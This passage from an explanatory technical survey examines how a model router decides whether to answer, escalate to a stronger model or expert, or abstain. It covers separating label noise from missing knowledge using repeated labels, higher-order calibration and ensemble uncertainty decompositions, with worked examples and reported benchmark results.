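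They also compared ways of choosing which 10% of images to send to a radiologist, with the threshold at one half. Choosing by how much information the radiologist was likely to add gained 0.046 correct decisions per image, not much better than the 0.039 from choosing at random. Choosing by the expected effect on the decision gained 0.088. The correct label was the majority vote of the other four radiologists, so these figures measure agreement with colleagues rather than with a confirmed diagnosis.

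### A noisy expert

Human experts usually don't report the true label probabilities. Peale and colleagues extend their model to experts whose opinions are random draws from the label distribution. The router can still compute the expected loss of asking one expert or several, and each option can have its own fee.

Suppose 60% of experts would choose label A and 40% label B, and the reference label is the opinion of one more expert drawn at random. If the weak model answers A, it is wrong 40% of the time. Copying one expert's opinion is wrong whenever that expert and the reference disagree, which happens with probability

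0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48.

A majority of three experts chooses A with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648. It is therefore wrong with probability

0.648 × 0.4 + 0.352 × 0.6 ≈ 0.47.

With 25 experts the error rate is still 43%, and it approaches 40% only as the panel grows without limit. The weak model does better even if the experts work for free, because it always gives the most popular answer, while a small panel sometimes gives the less popular one.

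The same sum appears in the older analysis of the nearest-neighbour rule, which classifies a new case by copying the label of the most similar known case. With enough data, that label is in effect a random draw from the new case's own label distribution, so for two labels the rule errs with probability 2q(1 − q). Lecture notes by Davenport and Romberg (2017) contain a short derivation, and *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination* (Devroye, 1981) gives two proofs of the limit. It follows that copying one expert is at most twice as error-prone as giving the most probable label. The ratio is close to two when experts nearly always agree. With a 95/5 split, for example, the error rates are 9.5% and 5%. The gap in percentage points is widest with a 75/25 split, where the rates are 37.5% and 25%.

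A noisy expert can still help if the weak model picks the wrong label. When the weak model answers B, it is wrong 60% of the time. Consulting one expert for a fee of 0.10 brings the total cost to 0.58, which is slightly better than accepting the weak model's answer if the system can't abstain. Consulting three experts at 0.10 each would bring the total cost to 0.77.

Experts are more useful if the system needs a probability. If the forecast is the share of k experts who choose A, its expected Brier loss is q(1 − q)(1 + 1/k), which is 0.48 for one expert, 0.32 for three and 0.264 for ten. The overconfident weak model that gives A a probability of 95% has an expected loss of about 0.36, so escalating to one expert would increase the loss, while escalating to three would reduce it.

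All of this depends on what counts as the correct label. If the question has one true answer, A, and each expert independently gets it right 60% of the time, a single expert is wrong 40% of the time, a majority vote of three experts 35% and a majority vote of 25 experts 15%. *New Bounds on the Accuracy of Majority Voting for Multi-Class Classification* (2023) shows that, as the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate tends to 0 if the true label is the one voters choose most often, and to 1 if another label is more popular. When experts split 60/40, more opinions can therefore be very valuable or nearly useless, and it is impossible to tell which from the votes alone.

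### Experts who know more than the labels show

Many experts see more than the annotators saw, but treating an expert as a random draw from the label pool assumes that they don't. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) describes college advisors who learn about students' interests and struggles in regular meetings, while the algorithm has only administrative records.

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) develops a test for such extra information and applies it to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. The algorithm was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which estimates the risk of serious harm from nine patient characteristics. The doctors' decisions to admit or discharge were right 55% of the time. Admitting patients who scored above 1 and discharging the rest would have been right 60% of the time, and would have identified nearly as many of the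 patients who needed hospital care (98% against 99%). On accuracy alone, escalating to the doctors seems worse than relying on the score.

The test pairs patients who are identical on all nine characteristics and swaps the doctors' decisions within each pair. If the doctors knew nothing beyond those characteristics, the swaps would reduce errors about as often as they increased them. Among 1,000 pairs, swapping increased errors in 42 and reduced them in 2, so the doctors were evidently using information that the score leaves out. This may include whether a patient takes blood thinners, which a doctor can ask about.

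By escalating to the doctor, a router can then reduce some of the loss that looks irreducible from the nine characteristics. Suppose similar records lead to harm 60% of the time, but a doctor who talks to the patient predicts the outcome correctly 90% of the time. From the records, the decision tree sets IL at 0.40 and RL at zero, so it abstains when β is 0.35. Escalating would give an expected loss of 0.20, made up of 0.10 for the doctor's errors and a 0.10 penalty for escalating.

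However, a swap made a difference in only 44 pairs, a small share of the total, so the test is better evidence that the extra information exists than that it is worth a doctor's time. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) looked at where such information helps in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*. They grouped patients whom no algorithm of a given class could tell apart and checked whether radiologists' opinions predicted the outcome within each group. The radiologists did not beat the algorithms on average, but their judgment improved the predictions for nearly 30% of patients, and the method identified these patients in advance.

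Peale and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the strong model is better everywhere. The general escalation rule, which compares the two expected losses, still holds. But an operator has to measure the expert's loss in actual practice, because annotations made from the X-ray alone can't show what a doctor would learn at the bedside.

### Imperfect strong models and uncertain costs

Many strong models also fall short of the true label probabilities. *EpiArb* (2026) cites studies of machine translation and of grading answers against a rubric in which stronger models were not better on every item. More reasoning may not help when the labels are human opinions. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) found that longer reasoning did not significantly change how well models predicted the spread of annotators' labels. In Peale and colleagues'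 experiments, the strong model is the recorded distribution of human labels, so it satisfies the assumption by construction.

The cost model can include a strong model that has a reducible loss r of its own. Escalating then costs IL + r + α, and it beats answering only when RL − r > α. For the learnable queries in the table, escalating costs 0.30 if r is 0.15 and is still the best action. If r is 0.25, escalating costs 0.40 and abstaining is better.

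In the worst case, r exceeds RL. *System Switch* (2026) tested fast models that pass their least confident decisions to a slower reasoning model. One of the fast models had been trained for the task and was more accurate than the reasoning model. Passing on its least confident decisions did better than passing on random ones, but it did not beat the fast model alone at any escalation rate. An operator who compared the router only with random escalation would have judged it a success.

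The same experiment shows why a fixed fee can be unrealistic. The reasoning model wrote a median of 1,300 tokens per decision, while the system had to decide every half second, so escalating 30% of decisions in real time was impossible whatever the fee. The penalty for abstaining can vary too, since it is worse to leave a question about chest pain unanswered than one about a film. If the operator knows how the fee and penalty vary, the decision tree still works with a separate α and β for each query.

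Small errors in the assumed costs do limited damage. If an operator sets β at 0.35 when the true value is 0.45, the router abstains on the noisy and learnable queries at a cost of 0.45 instead of escalating them at a cost of 0.40. This adds 0.05 per query, and an error of 0.10 in β can never add more than 0.10. Errors in IL and RL are harder to avoid, because the router has to estimate both before seeing the strong model's answer.

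## How can repeated labels separate noise from missing knowledge?

To estimate the irreducible and reducible losses (IL and RL), a router needs data on how much the correct label varies for a single input. An ordinary dataset, with one label per input, doesn't contain this.

### Two groups with the same forecast

Group A is the coin tosses from the earlier example, and group B is the questions with certain answers, half of them yes and half no. The calibrated weak model gives "yes" a probability of 50% for every item in both groups.

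*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which doctors judge from X-ray scans whether a bone needs a cast. In group A, doctors are evenly split on every scan. In group B, they agree about each scan, but the model hasn't learned to detect the features they rely on.

If one doctor labels each scan, about half the labels in each group are yes. Adding more scans doesn't help distinguish the groups, because each scan still has only one label. A better model that predicted group B's labels would prove that knowledge was missing, but failing to build one wouldn't prove that the labels were noisy. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) cites a general result by Barber (2020) that, without assumptions about the true probabilities, single labels can't show how close a model's forecasts are to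 them.

A second, independent opinion on each scan separates the groups:

| Two labels | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Both yes | 25% | 50% |
| One of each | 50% | 0% |
| Both no | 25% | 50% |

Two labels for the same scan agree half the time in group A and always in group B. In group A, the chance that ten pairs in a row agree is 1 in 1,024, so a few scans labeled twice are enough to tell the groups apart.

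Peale and colleagues compute the Brier score by adding the squared errors for every possible label, which doubles the earlier yes-or-no figures. On this scale, the irreducible loss is 1 − Σ q(y | x)², which is the probability that two independent labels for x disagree. The weak model's total loss is 0.50 in both groups, but it is all irreducible in group A and all reducible in group B. Escalating therefore gains nothing in group A.

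### Higher-order calibration

A higher-order predictor outputs a mixture instead of a single forecast. A mixture is a set of possible label distributions with a weight on each. The right mixture for group A puts all its weight on a 50% chance of yes, while the right mixture for group B puts half its weight on a 0% chance and half on a 100% chance.

Ahdritz and colleagues group together all inputs that receive the same predicted mixture. They call a predictor higher-order calibrated if, in every group, the predicted mixture equals the actual mixture of true label distributions. Ordinary calibration requires only that the two mixtures have the same average.

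Under this condition, averaging the irreducible loss over the predicted mixture gives the group's true average irreducible loss. The rest of the expected loss comes from the spread of the true distributions around their mean, and a better model could remove it. This guarantee holds only for group averages. For example, suppose half the inputs in a group have labels that are coin flips, the other half have labels that are certain, and the predictor can't tell them apart. It will then estimate an irreducible loss of 0.25 for every input, which is the correct group average but is wrong for each input.

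Nobody observes the true label distributions directly, so Ahdritz and colleagues work with k-snapshots, which are sets of k independent labels for the same input. A predictor is kth-order calibrated if, within each group of inputs, the k-snapshots occur as often as it predicts. With k = 1, this is ordinary calibration, and as k grows, it approaches full higher-order calibration.

The remaining error is the Wasserstein distance between the predicted mixture and the true one, which is the smallest average change in probabilities, summed over labels, that turns one into the other. It is at most 2. With ℓ possible labels, using k-snapshots (k labels per input) instead of the true distributions adds at most ℓ/(2√k) to the error. This bound is 0.1 for a yes-or-no question with 100 labels per input, but 0.71 for ten categories with 50 labels per input, which is a weak guarantee.

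The method can be useful in practice with about 50 labels per image. Ahdritz and colleagues applied it to CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs with about that many labels each. When the method attributed most of the uncertainty to missing knowledge, the images were mainly odd angles and close crops that people recognised easily. When it attributed the uncertainty to noise, most of the images were blurry or otherwise ambiguous, but annotators also disagreed about a few that looked clear, including one of a cat in someone's arms.

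### Predicting pairs of labels

Johnson and colleagues had already studied the case k = 2. They trained a model to predict two independent labels for the same input, and let it see the first label when predicting the second. They compared this to a student peeking at a neighbour's answer, which helps only if the student doesn't already know the answer.

In group A, seeing that the first label is yes leaves the probability of a second yes at 50%. In group B, it raises the probability to 100%. Write p(y) for the model's probability of label y, and p(y | y) for its probability of y once it has seen y as the first label. Johnson and colleagues define

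V(y) = p(y) × (p(y | y) − p(y)).

V(y) is 0 in group A and 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25 in group B. If the model is calibrated on pairs, V(y) equals the variance of the true probability of y among the inputs the model treats alike. Adding V(yes) and V(no) in group B gives 0.50, the reducible loss on the doubled Brier scale.

The approach needs pairs of labels only for training. To check an answer later, the model treats it as if an expert had given it and computes how much its probability for that answer rises. If V is 0.0005 for a set of inputs, the true probability is within 0.1 of the forecast for at least 95% of them. This guarantee also assumes that the model is calibrated on pairs. On a small dataset, some of the trained models overfitted and produced negative variances, which are impossible.

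Johnson and colleagues tested the estimates on CIFAR-10H by comparing V, summed over the ten categories, with the actual squared gap between the forecasts and the annotators' label shares. The better of their two models predicted an average gap of 0.054, and the actual gap was 0.052. For an ordinary network, treating all the doubt as missing knowledge gave a predicted gap of 0.142, but the actual gap was 0.065.

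### Bin and estimate

Training on pairs changes the weak model. Peale and colleagues use a simpler method from Ahdritz and colleagues that can be added to a finished model. It requires a calibration set, which is a sample of queries like those the router will face, with k labels for each. The procedure has five steps:

1. Divide the inputs into bins, for example by the weak model's predicted label and its confidence.
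2. For each calibration input in a bin, store the weak model's forecast p and the snapshot mean ȳ, which is the share of the k labels that went to each answer.
3. Optionally, recalibrate the weak model by replacing its forecasts in each bin with the average of the snapshot means there.
4. Estimate both losses for the bin. If L(q, p) is the expected loss of forecast p when the true distribution is q, then IL is the average of L(ȳ, ȳ), and RL is the average of L(ȳ, p) minus IL.
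5. For a new query, find its bin and take the cheapest action: answer at IL + RL, escalate at IL + α or abstain at β.

The fee α and the penalty β appear only in the last step, and the loss function only in the last two. An operator can therefore change any of them and still reuse the stored forecasts and snapshot means.

For example, suppose a bin contains four inputs, each with many labels, and the shares of yes labels are 100%, 100%, 60% and 20%. The weak model gives all four an 80% chance of yes, and recalibration lowers this to 70%. Under error counting, the system answers yes and is wrong 30% of the time. A strong model that knew the label shares would answer yes to the first three inputs and no to the last, and be wrong 15% of the time.

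Now suppose a wrong yes becomes three times as costly as a wrong no. The system should then say yes only when it is at least 75% sure, so the recalibrated weak model answers no, at an average loss of 0.70. The strong model's loss is 0.20. With β at 0.35, the same four records lead to different actions:

| Loss | Fee α | Cost of answering | Cost of escalating | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error counting | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.25 | Escalate |
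| Error counting | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.35 | Answer |
| Wrong yes costs 3 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Escalate |
| Wrong yes costs 3 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.40 | Abstain |

Without recalibration, the weak model would keep its original forecast of 80% and still answer yes under the new loss, and its average loss would be 0.90 instead of 0.70. However, Peale and colleagues recommend skipping recalibration if the weak model is already very good, because giving every input in a bin the same forecast may throw away useful information.

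### How close the router comes to the best one

Theorem 4.1 of Peale and colleagues bounds how much errors in the estimated mixtures can raise the router's average cost. It assumes that the loss lies between 0 and B, that the weak model gives each bin a single forecast that no other bin shares, and that every estimated mixture is within a Wasserstein distance ε of the true one. The router's average cost is then at most Bε above that of a benchmark router. This holds for every proper loss with that range and for every α and β, even if the weak model isn't calibrated.

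The benchmark is the best router whose only input is the weak model's forecast. For each forecast, it picks the action with the lowest true average loss, but it must take that same action on every query with that forecast.

The bound holds because shifting the true label probabilities by a total of ε changes the expected loss by at most Bε/2. The estimated loss from answering or escalating is therefore off by at most that much, and the loss from abstaining is known exactly. The router takes the action with the lowest estimated loss. At worst, it underestimates that action's loss by Bε/2 and overestimates the best action's loss by the same amount, so the chosen action's expected loss is at most Bε higher than the best action's.

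Suppose the router estimates that half the inputs in group B have a 5% chance of yes and half have a 95% chance, when the true chances are 0% and 100%. The distance is 0.10, so under error counting, where B = 1, the excess cost is at most 0.10 per query. The router estimates RL as 0.45, but the true value is 0.50. It therefore makes a mistake only if the fee is between these values, and loses at most 0.05.

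The theorem guarantees less with realistic numbers of labels. For yes-or-no questions with 100 labels per input, ε can be as large as 0.1 under the general bound, even with unlimited inputs. The bound then permits an excess of 0.10 wrong answers per query, as large as the escalation fee in the earlier examples. Actual losses may be much smaller, but an operator would have to measure them.

### What coarse bins lose

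Matching the benchmark may not be good enough either. If groups A and B are in the same dataset, the weak model's forecast is 50% for both, so the benchmark has to escalate all of their queries or none.

Lemma D.1 of Peale and colleagues gives the price of treating a whole bin alike when abstaining isn't an option. Compared with choosing the best action for each query, the best single action for the bin costs at most

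½ × average of |RL(x) − mean RL|

more per query. The bound is tight, because the excess equals it when the fee is the mean RL.

Suppose a bin contains equal numbers of queries from groups A and B. On the doubled Brier scale, RL is 0 for group A and 0.50 for group B, so the mean is 0.25 and the bound is 0.125. With a fee of 0.25, escalating everything and escalating nothing both add 0.25 to IL, while escalating only group B would add 0.125. With a fee of 0.10, the router escalates everything, which adds 0.10, while escalating only group B would add 0.05.

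The examples in a bin can therefore differ widely in noise without harming the choice between answering and escalating, as long as their RL is similar. If the system can also abstain, differences in IL matter too.

Narrower ranges of confidence wouldn't split this bin, because all its forecasts are the same. Peale and colleagues suggest adding features that may track noise, such as how blurry an image is. In one of their simulations, the best router with 10 bins based on the input did better than the best router with 30 bins based on the weak model's forecast.

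More bins also mean fewer calibration inputs in each. Dividing up every possible combination of probabilities for ten categories would create far too many bins, so Peale and colleagues group inputs by predicted category and ten ranges of confidence. For CIFAR-10H, this gives 100 bins for 5,000 calibration images, an average of 50 per bin.

### The bias from few labels

Step 4 of the procedure treats the snapshot mean as the true label distribution. With few labels, this makes inputs look less noisy than they are. If k = 2, half the coin-flip inputs in group A get two identical labels, so the procedure treats them as certain and gives them an IL of 0. The other half get one label of each kind and the correct IL of 0.50. The average is 0.25, half the true value.

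In general, the share of k labels that go to answer y has a variance of q(1 − q)/k, where q is the true probability of y. This raises the average of the squared shares, so for the Brier score

average estimated IL = (k − 1)/k × true IL.

The estimate of the weak model's total loss has no such bias, because it is the average loss over the individual labels. In group A it stays at 0.50, so the missing 0.25 is counted as reducible loss. With any fee below 0.25, the router will escalate coin flips instead of answering them, which is the mistake the procedure was meant to prevent.

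Multiplying the estimated IL by k/(k − 1) corrects it, and subtracting the result from the total loss gives RL. For k = 2, computing the corrected IL amounts to counting how often the two labels disagree. For yes-or-no labels, Ahdritz and colleagues prove more generally that k labels per input give unbiased estimates of the averages of q, q² and so on up to qᵏ. The Brier score needs only the averages of q and q².

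Peale and colleagues recommend such corrections when k is small, but use the plain snapshot mean in their own experiments. Omitting the correction hardly matters for ChaosNLI, a set of sentence pairs for natural language inference with 100 labels per pair. SNLI, which they also use, has only five labels per pair, so the uncorrected Brier estimate of IL is 20% too low. The error can't show up in their SNLI tests, because the strong model's forecast there is the distribution of those same five labels.

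Error counting is harder to correct. The table shows the average estimate of IL for coin flips, for which the true value is 0.50 under both losses:

| Labels per input | Brier score (doubled scale) | Error counting |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| 50 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.495 | 0.46 |

Under error counting with ten labels, coin flips seem to have an RL of 0.12, so a router with a fee of 0.10 would still escalate them rather than answer. Coin flips are the worst case, though. If the labels split 80/20, five labels give an average noise estimate of 0.19, close to the true 0.20.

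No formula can remove this bias completely, because different mixtures can produce the same snapshots. Suppose that in one group, half the inputs have a 25% chance of yes and half have a 75% chance. In another, three quarters have a 50% chance, one eighth are certainly yes and one eighth are certainly no. With two or three labels per input, each combination of labels is as common in one group as in the other. Yet if the weak model's forecast is always 50%, a strong model that knew each input's chance of yes would raise accuracy by 25 percentage points in the first group and by 12.5 in the second. Four labels per input can distinguish the groups, but the difference is small. All four agree on 32% of inputs in the first group and 34% in the second.

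An operator can at least estimate a range for IL under error counting. The plain estimate is too low on average. A second estimate, which chooses the majority answer from all but one of the labels and tests it on the remaining label, is never too low on average. If both estimates lead to the same action, the bias doesn't matter.

Log loss also needs more labels than the Brier score. Ahdritz and colleagues recommend the Brier score for most purposes, since the two scores' measures of noise differ by at most 0.15 when both run from 0 to 1.

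### What repeated labels cost

For the Brier score, two labels per input are enough if there are enough inputs. Ahdritz and colleagues' general formula requires about 74,000 pairs in a bin to estimate IL to within 0.05, on the doubled scale, with 95% confidence. Counting disagreements directly requires only about 740, by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average.

Ahdritz and colleagues leave open whether it is better to buy more labels per input or to label more inputs. For the Brier score, the answer depends on the mix of inputs in the bin. Suppose the operator buys 1,000 labels for a bin of pure coin flips. The standard error of the corrected IL is 0.022 with two labels per input and 0.007 with ten, so more labels per input are better. If only half the inputs are coin flips and the rest are certain, the standard error is 0.019 with two labels per input, 0.018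 with three and 0.026 with ten. If this mixed bin has only 50 inputs, the standard error can't fall below about 0.035, however many people label each input.

The operator needs enough traffic to recover the cost of the labels. If a label costs 10 cents, collecting two for each of 5,000 queries costs $1,000. In the earlier 1,000-query example, the confidence-based router wasted 150 escalations on coin flips. At 5 cents each, avoiding them saves $7.50 per 1,000 queries, so the operator recovers the $1,000 after about 133,000 queries, or sooner if the saved escalations are used for queries that benefit from them. The operator can keep using the same labels when prices change, but will probably need new ones if users start sending different kinds of queries.

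The labels must also be independent. If a second annotator copies the first on 20% of items whose labels are coin flips, the labels disagree 40% of the time instead of 50%. The estimated IL falls to 0.40, and the other 0.10 looks reducible. Asking the same person twice may cause the same problem.

Ahdritz and colleagues point out that labels are easy to repeat when a small model is learning to imitate a large one, because the large model can answer the same query many times. But these labels show how the large model's answers vary, so if it is guessing, its missing knowledge will look like noise. For some questions, repeated labels don't exist. A hospital can ask several doctors whether a patient is likely to recover, but it will observe only one outcome.

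## Can the two kinds of uncertainty be separated without repeated labels?

Without repeated labels, a method needs another source of information about a model's epistemic uncertainty, usually disagreement among several models.

### Splitting an ensemble's entropy

An ensemble is a set of models, called members, that all do the same task. The simplest way to build one is to train the same network several times from different random starting weights. Bayesian methods learn a probability distribution over a network's weights, and each draw from it acts as a member. Monte Carlo dropout, a variant that needs less compute, switches off random parts of a single network each time it predicts.

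Members that have learned the true probabilities will agree, even on a coin toss. Where the training data leave a question open, members may settle on different answers. To turn this idea into numbers, let pᵢ be the forecast of member i for one query, p̄ the average forecast and H the entropy. Then

H(p̄) = average of H(pᵢ) + I.

The left-hand side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the members counts as aleatoric, and the remainder, I, counts as epistemic. I is the mutual information between the label and the choice of member, which is how much the uncertainty about the label would fall, on average, if one learned which member to believe. With two members, a yes-or-no question and entropy in bits, three ensembles with the same average forecast of 50% give:

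| Members' chances of yes | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 90% and 10% | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 100% and 0% | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose one member in the second row is right, each member is equally likely to be the right one, and the strong model always gives the right member's answer. Escalating then raises accuracy from 50% to 90%. In the first row, escalating gains nothing if the members are right.

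However, the members' spread has to match what is unknown. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) warns that mutual information is a meaningful measure only if the prior and likelihood are well specified, meaning that the assumptions about which models are plausible and how they produce labels fit the facts. Higher-order calibration can check the spread, but it requires repeated labels.

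In the X-ray example, if no member of an ensemble can detect the features that the doctors in group B rely on, every member will predict 50%. The split then gives 1 bit of aleatoric uncertainty and no epistemic uncertainty, when the correct values are the reverse.

*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) also shows that when a small ensemble's average prediction is confident, only a limited share of its total uncertainty can count as epistemic. Suppose five members give yes an average probability of 98%. They disagree most if four are certain of yes and the fifth gives it 90%, and even then only 34% of the total uncertainty counts as epistemic. With 50 members, the average would still be 98% if 49 were certain of yes and one were certain of no, and all of the uncertainty would then be epistemic.

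This limit does little direct harm to a router, because a correct forecast of 98% leaves at most 2 points to gain, but it distorts averages over a dataset. Christensen and colleagues trained image classifiers with 4 to 41 million parameters, and the epistemic share of the uncertainty fell to about 20% for the largest. Larger models were also more accurate, so some of the fall in epistemic uncertainty may be real. However, the aleatoric estimate also fell, even though the images were the same.

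### Do the two estimates measure different things?

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) applied the entropy split to twelve methods that produce several forecasts per image. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve. At that level, a router would escalate nearly the same images whichever estimate it used.

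Some correlation between the two kinds of uncertainty is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are rarer in ImageNet's training data and models have fewer examples to learn from. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this explains a correlation of at most 0.45. They also found a pair of estimates from different methods with a correlation of only 0.15. One was an ordinary classifier's uncertainty, and the other was the distance between an image's internal features and those of the training images. The distance was unrelated to annotators' disagreement and detected corrupted images better than the other methods did. But it had been tuned on the same corruptions at the same severity, and its advantage disappeared when the severity went up one level.

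de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, object that correlation is the wrong test. If noisy inputs are also the ones a model knows least about, two perfect estimates will be correlated. Nor does a low correlation prove success, since two meaningless numbers would also have one. *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.048 for an object detector and treats it as confirming the separation, which is more than the figure can support.

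De Jong and colleagues changed one kind of uncertainty at a time. In one experiment, they trained models on between 1% and 100% of the data, which should change only the epistemic estimate. In the other, they shuffled between 0% and 100% of the labels, which should change only the aleatoric one. They then measured how closely each estimate followed the error rate.

For an ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet, the epistemic estimate behaved almost exactly as it should. Its correlation with the error rate was 0.97 when the amount of data changed and about 0.02 when the label noise changed. The aleatoric estimate followed the label noise but also had an absolute correlation of 0.95 with errors due to a lack of data. These results are fairly encouraging for choosing whether to answer or escalate, which needs only the epistemic estimate, but not for choosing whether to escalate or abstain.

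The result did not hold after fine-tuning. De Jong and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of an ImageNet-pretrained network on CIFAR-10. The copies hardly disagreed, perhaps because they had started from the same weights. Each estimate had a correlation of at least 0.90 with the errors it was not supposed to reflect. For the epistemic estimate, that correlation was 0.31 in models trained from scratch.

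### The label-noise injection study

Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, found a similar contrast. They replaced 10% to 50% of the training labels in CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) with random labels. They then trained Bayesian networks on this data, drew 50 forecasts for each image in a clean test set and averaged the two estimates over that set.

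Their measure is the percentage change in the epistemic estimate divided by the percentage change in the aleatoric estimate, both relative to training without added noise. It should be zero, because random labels add noise without changing the images. At 1, the two estimates change in step, and Toure and Stephens treat anything above 0.3 as substantial contamination. For mutual information, the ratios (ignoring the sign) were:

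| Labels replaced | Fashion-MNIST, whole network trained | CIFAR-10, whole network trained | CIFAR-10, frozen pretrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.023 | 0.040 | 1.830 |
| 20% | 0.010 | 0.012 | 1.344 |
| 30% | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.991 |
| 40% | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.832 |
| 50% | 0.009 | 0.020 | 0.737 |

In the last column, only the final part of the network was Bayesian, and the rest was frozen at its pretrained weights. With 10% of labels replaced, each 1% change in the aleatoric estimate came with a 1.8% change in the epistemic one. Toure and Stephens also tried their own measure, which divides each class's variance across the forecasts by twice its mean probability, then adds up the results. It did slightly better than mutual information in nine of the ten cases with full training and slightly worse in all five with the frozen network.

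They attribute the contrast to how the networks were trained, though the frozen network also had a different architecture. They also suggest that pretraining partly explains the high correlations that Mucsányi and colleagues found. Pretraining can't be the whole explanation because, according to de Jong and colleagues, the CIFAR-10 models in that benchmark were trained from scratch, and most of their correlations were even higher than those on ImageNet.

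The low ratios are also weaker evidence for routing than they look. The added noise affected every image equally, and in that case a confidence threshold can already rank queries correctly. A router needs to tell noisy queries from clean ones, and you can't tell from an average over the test set whether an estimate does that. De Jong and colleagues note the same limitation in their experiments.

### Tests against known probabilities

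Checking uncertainty estimates query by query requires knowing the true uncertainty. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) kept the inputs of 13 real datasets but generated new numerical targets from known random functions with known noise. This let them calculate how uncertain a learner should be about each input, given the training data.

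For epistemic uncertainty, most of the methods try to estimate the variance among the functions that remain plausible given the training data. This variance had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the true aleatoric uncertainty. Most methods' two estimates had a correlation between 0.33 and 0.57, so by this measure they are less entangled than the earlier benchmark suggested. Wizgall and colleagues' main definition of epistemic uncertainty also counts the model's bias, and under that definition the estimates were generally more entangled than the true values. The estimates were also not very accurate. Across 17 methods, their rank correlation with the true value ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty and, under the main definition, from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty, which is used to decide whether to escalate.

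Part of the reason is that disagreement misses a model's own bias. Under squared error, Wizgall and colleagues' epistemic uncertainty is the sum of two terms:

variance of the plausible functions + (model's prediction − their mean)².

Every method's estimate followed the variance of the plausible values for an input more closely than the full reducible loss, which also includes the squared difference between their mean and the model's prediction. If the plausible values average 10 with a variance of 1, and the model predicts 13, the reducible loss is 1 + 9 = 10. An ensemble whose members all err in the same direction might estimate it as only 1. These were regression tasks, so the figures may not carry over to classification.

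### One checkpoint has no ensemble

A language model usually comes as a single checkpoint, one fixed set of weights. With only one ensemble member, the average forecast is that member's forecast, so the total entropy equals the aleatoric term and the mutual information is zero. The weak model that is 52% confident about which of two rivers is longer has almost 1 bit of uncertainty, and the formula classifies all of it as aleatoric, although the model just hasn't learned the rivers' lengths. A router that relied on this result would estimate the reducible loss as zero and never escalate.

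Sampling many answers from the checkpoint doesn't help separate the two kinds of uncertainty, because every sample comes from the same distribution. More samples improve the estimate of the total entropy but don't reveal its cause. The formula requires a distribution over the weights. Liang and colleagues point out that this is hard to approximate because language models have so many parameters and outsiders often can't access them.

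### Substitutes for language models

Some researchers vary a small part of the weights. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) lists several such methods, including ensembles of LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained on top of a fixed model. These methods need access to the weights and additional training. The ensemble members also share nearly all their weights, so they may have the same problem as the fine-tuned image classifiers.

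Ou and colleagues tested 21 uncertainty methods on trivia, mathematics and programming. Two that measure agreement among sampled answers did best overall. They evaluated the scores on ranking, calibration and coverage, none of which measures whether a score separates noise from missing knowledge.

Other methods keep the weights fixed and vary the prompt. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) builds "ensembles" by giving each member different worked examples in its prompt. Disagreement between members then reflects how sensitive the model is to those examples. If the model lacks a fact, its answers may be equally uncertain whichever examples it sees.

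A third approach varies the meaning of the question. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) describes a method by Hou and colleagues that generates possible clarifications of a question and measures how much the entropy falls, on average, once the model has one. If a user asks for the capital of Georgia and the model is split evenly between Atlanta and Tbilisi, specifying the US state or the country removes all of the uncertainty, which is one bit. No clarification helps with the two rivers, so that bit of uncertainty remains. Hou and colleagues' measure detected ambiguous questions better than total entropy did.

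Ambiguity should be measured separately because ordinary uncertainty scores handle it badly. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports that existing scores work best when missing knowledge is the only source of uncertainty. They are too high when a question has several valid answers, and too low when a question is ambiguous, because the model often settles on one reading and answers consistently. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), adding a signal for ambiguity improved error prediction for every model and dataset tested. But the method learned from examples labelled as ambiguous or clear, so it still requires labelling.

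*Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) bounds the two kinds of uncertainty instead of estimating them. It measures how much uncertainty would remain if the prompt contained additional labelled examples. This is an upper bound on the aleatoric part, because even more examples might reduce the uncertainty further. Subtracting it from the total gives a lower bound on the epistemic part. The proof assumes that the model's predictions follow a consistent probability model.

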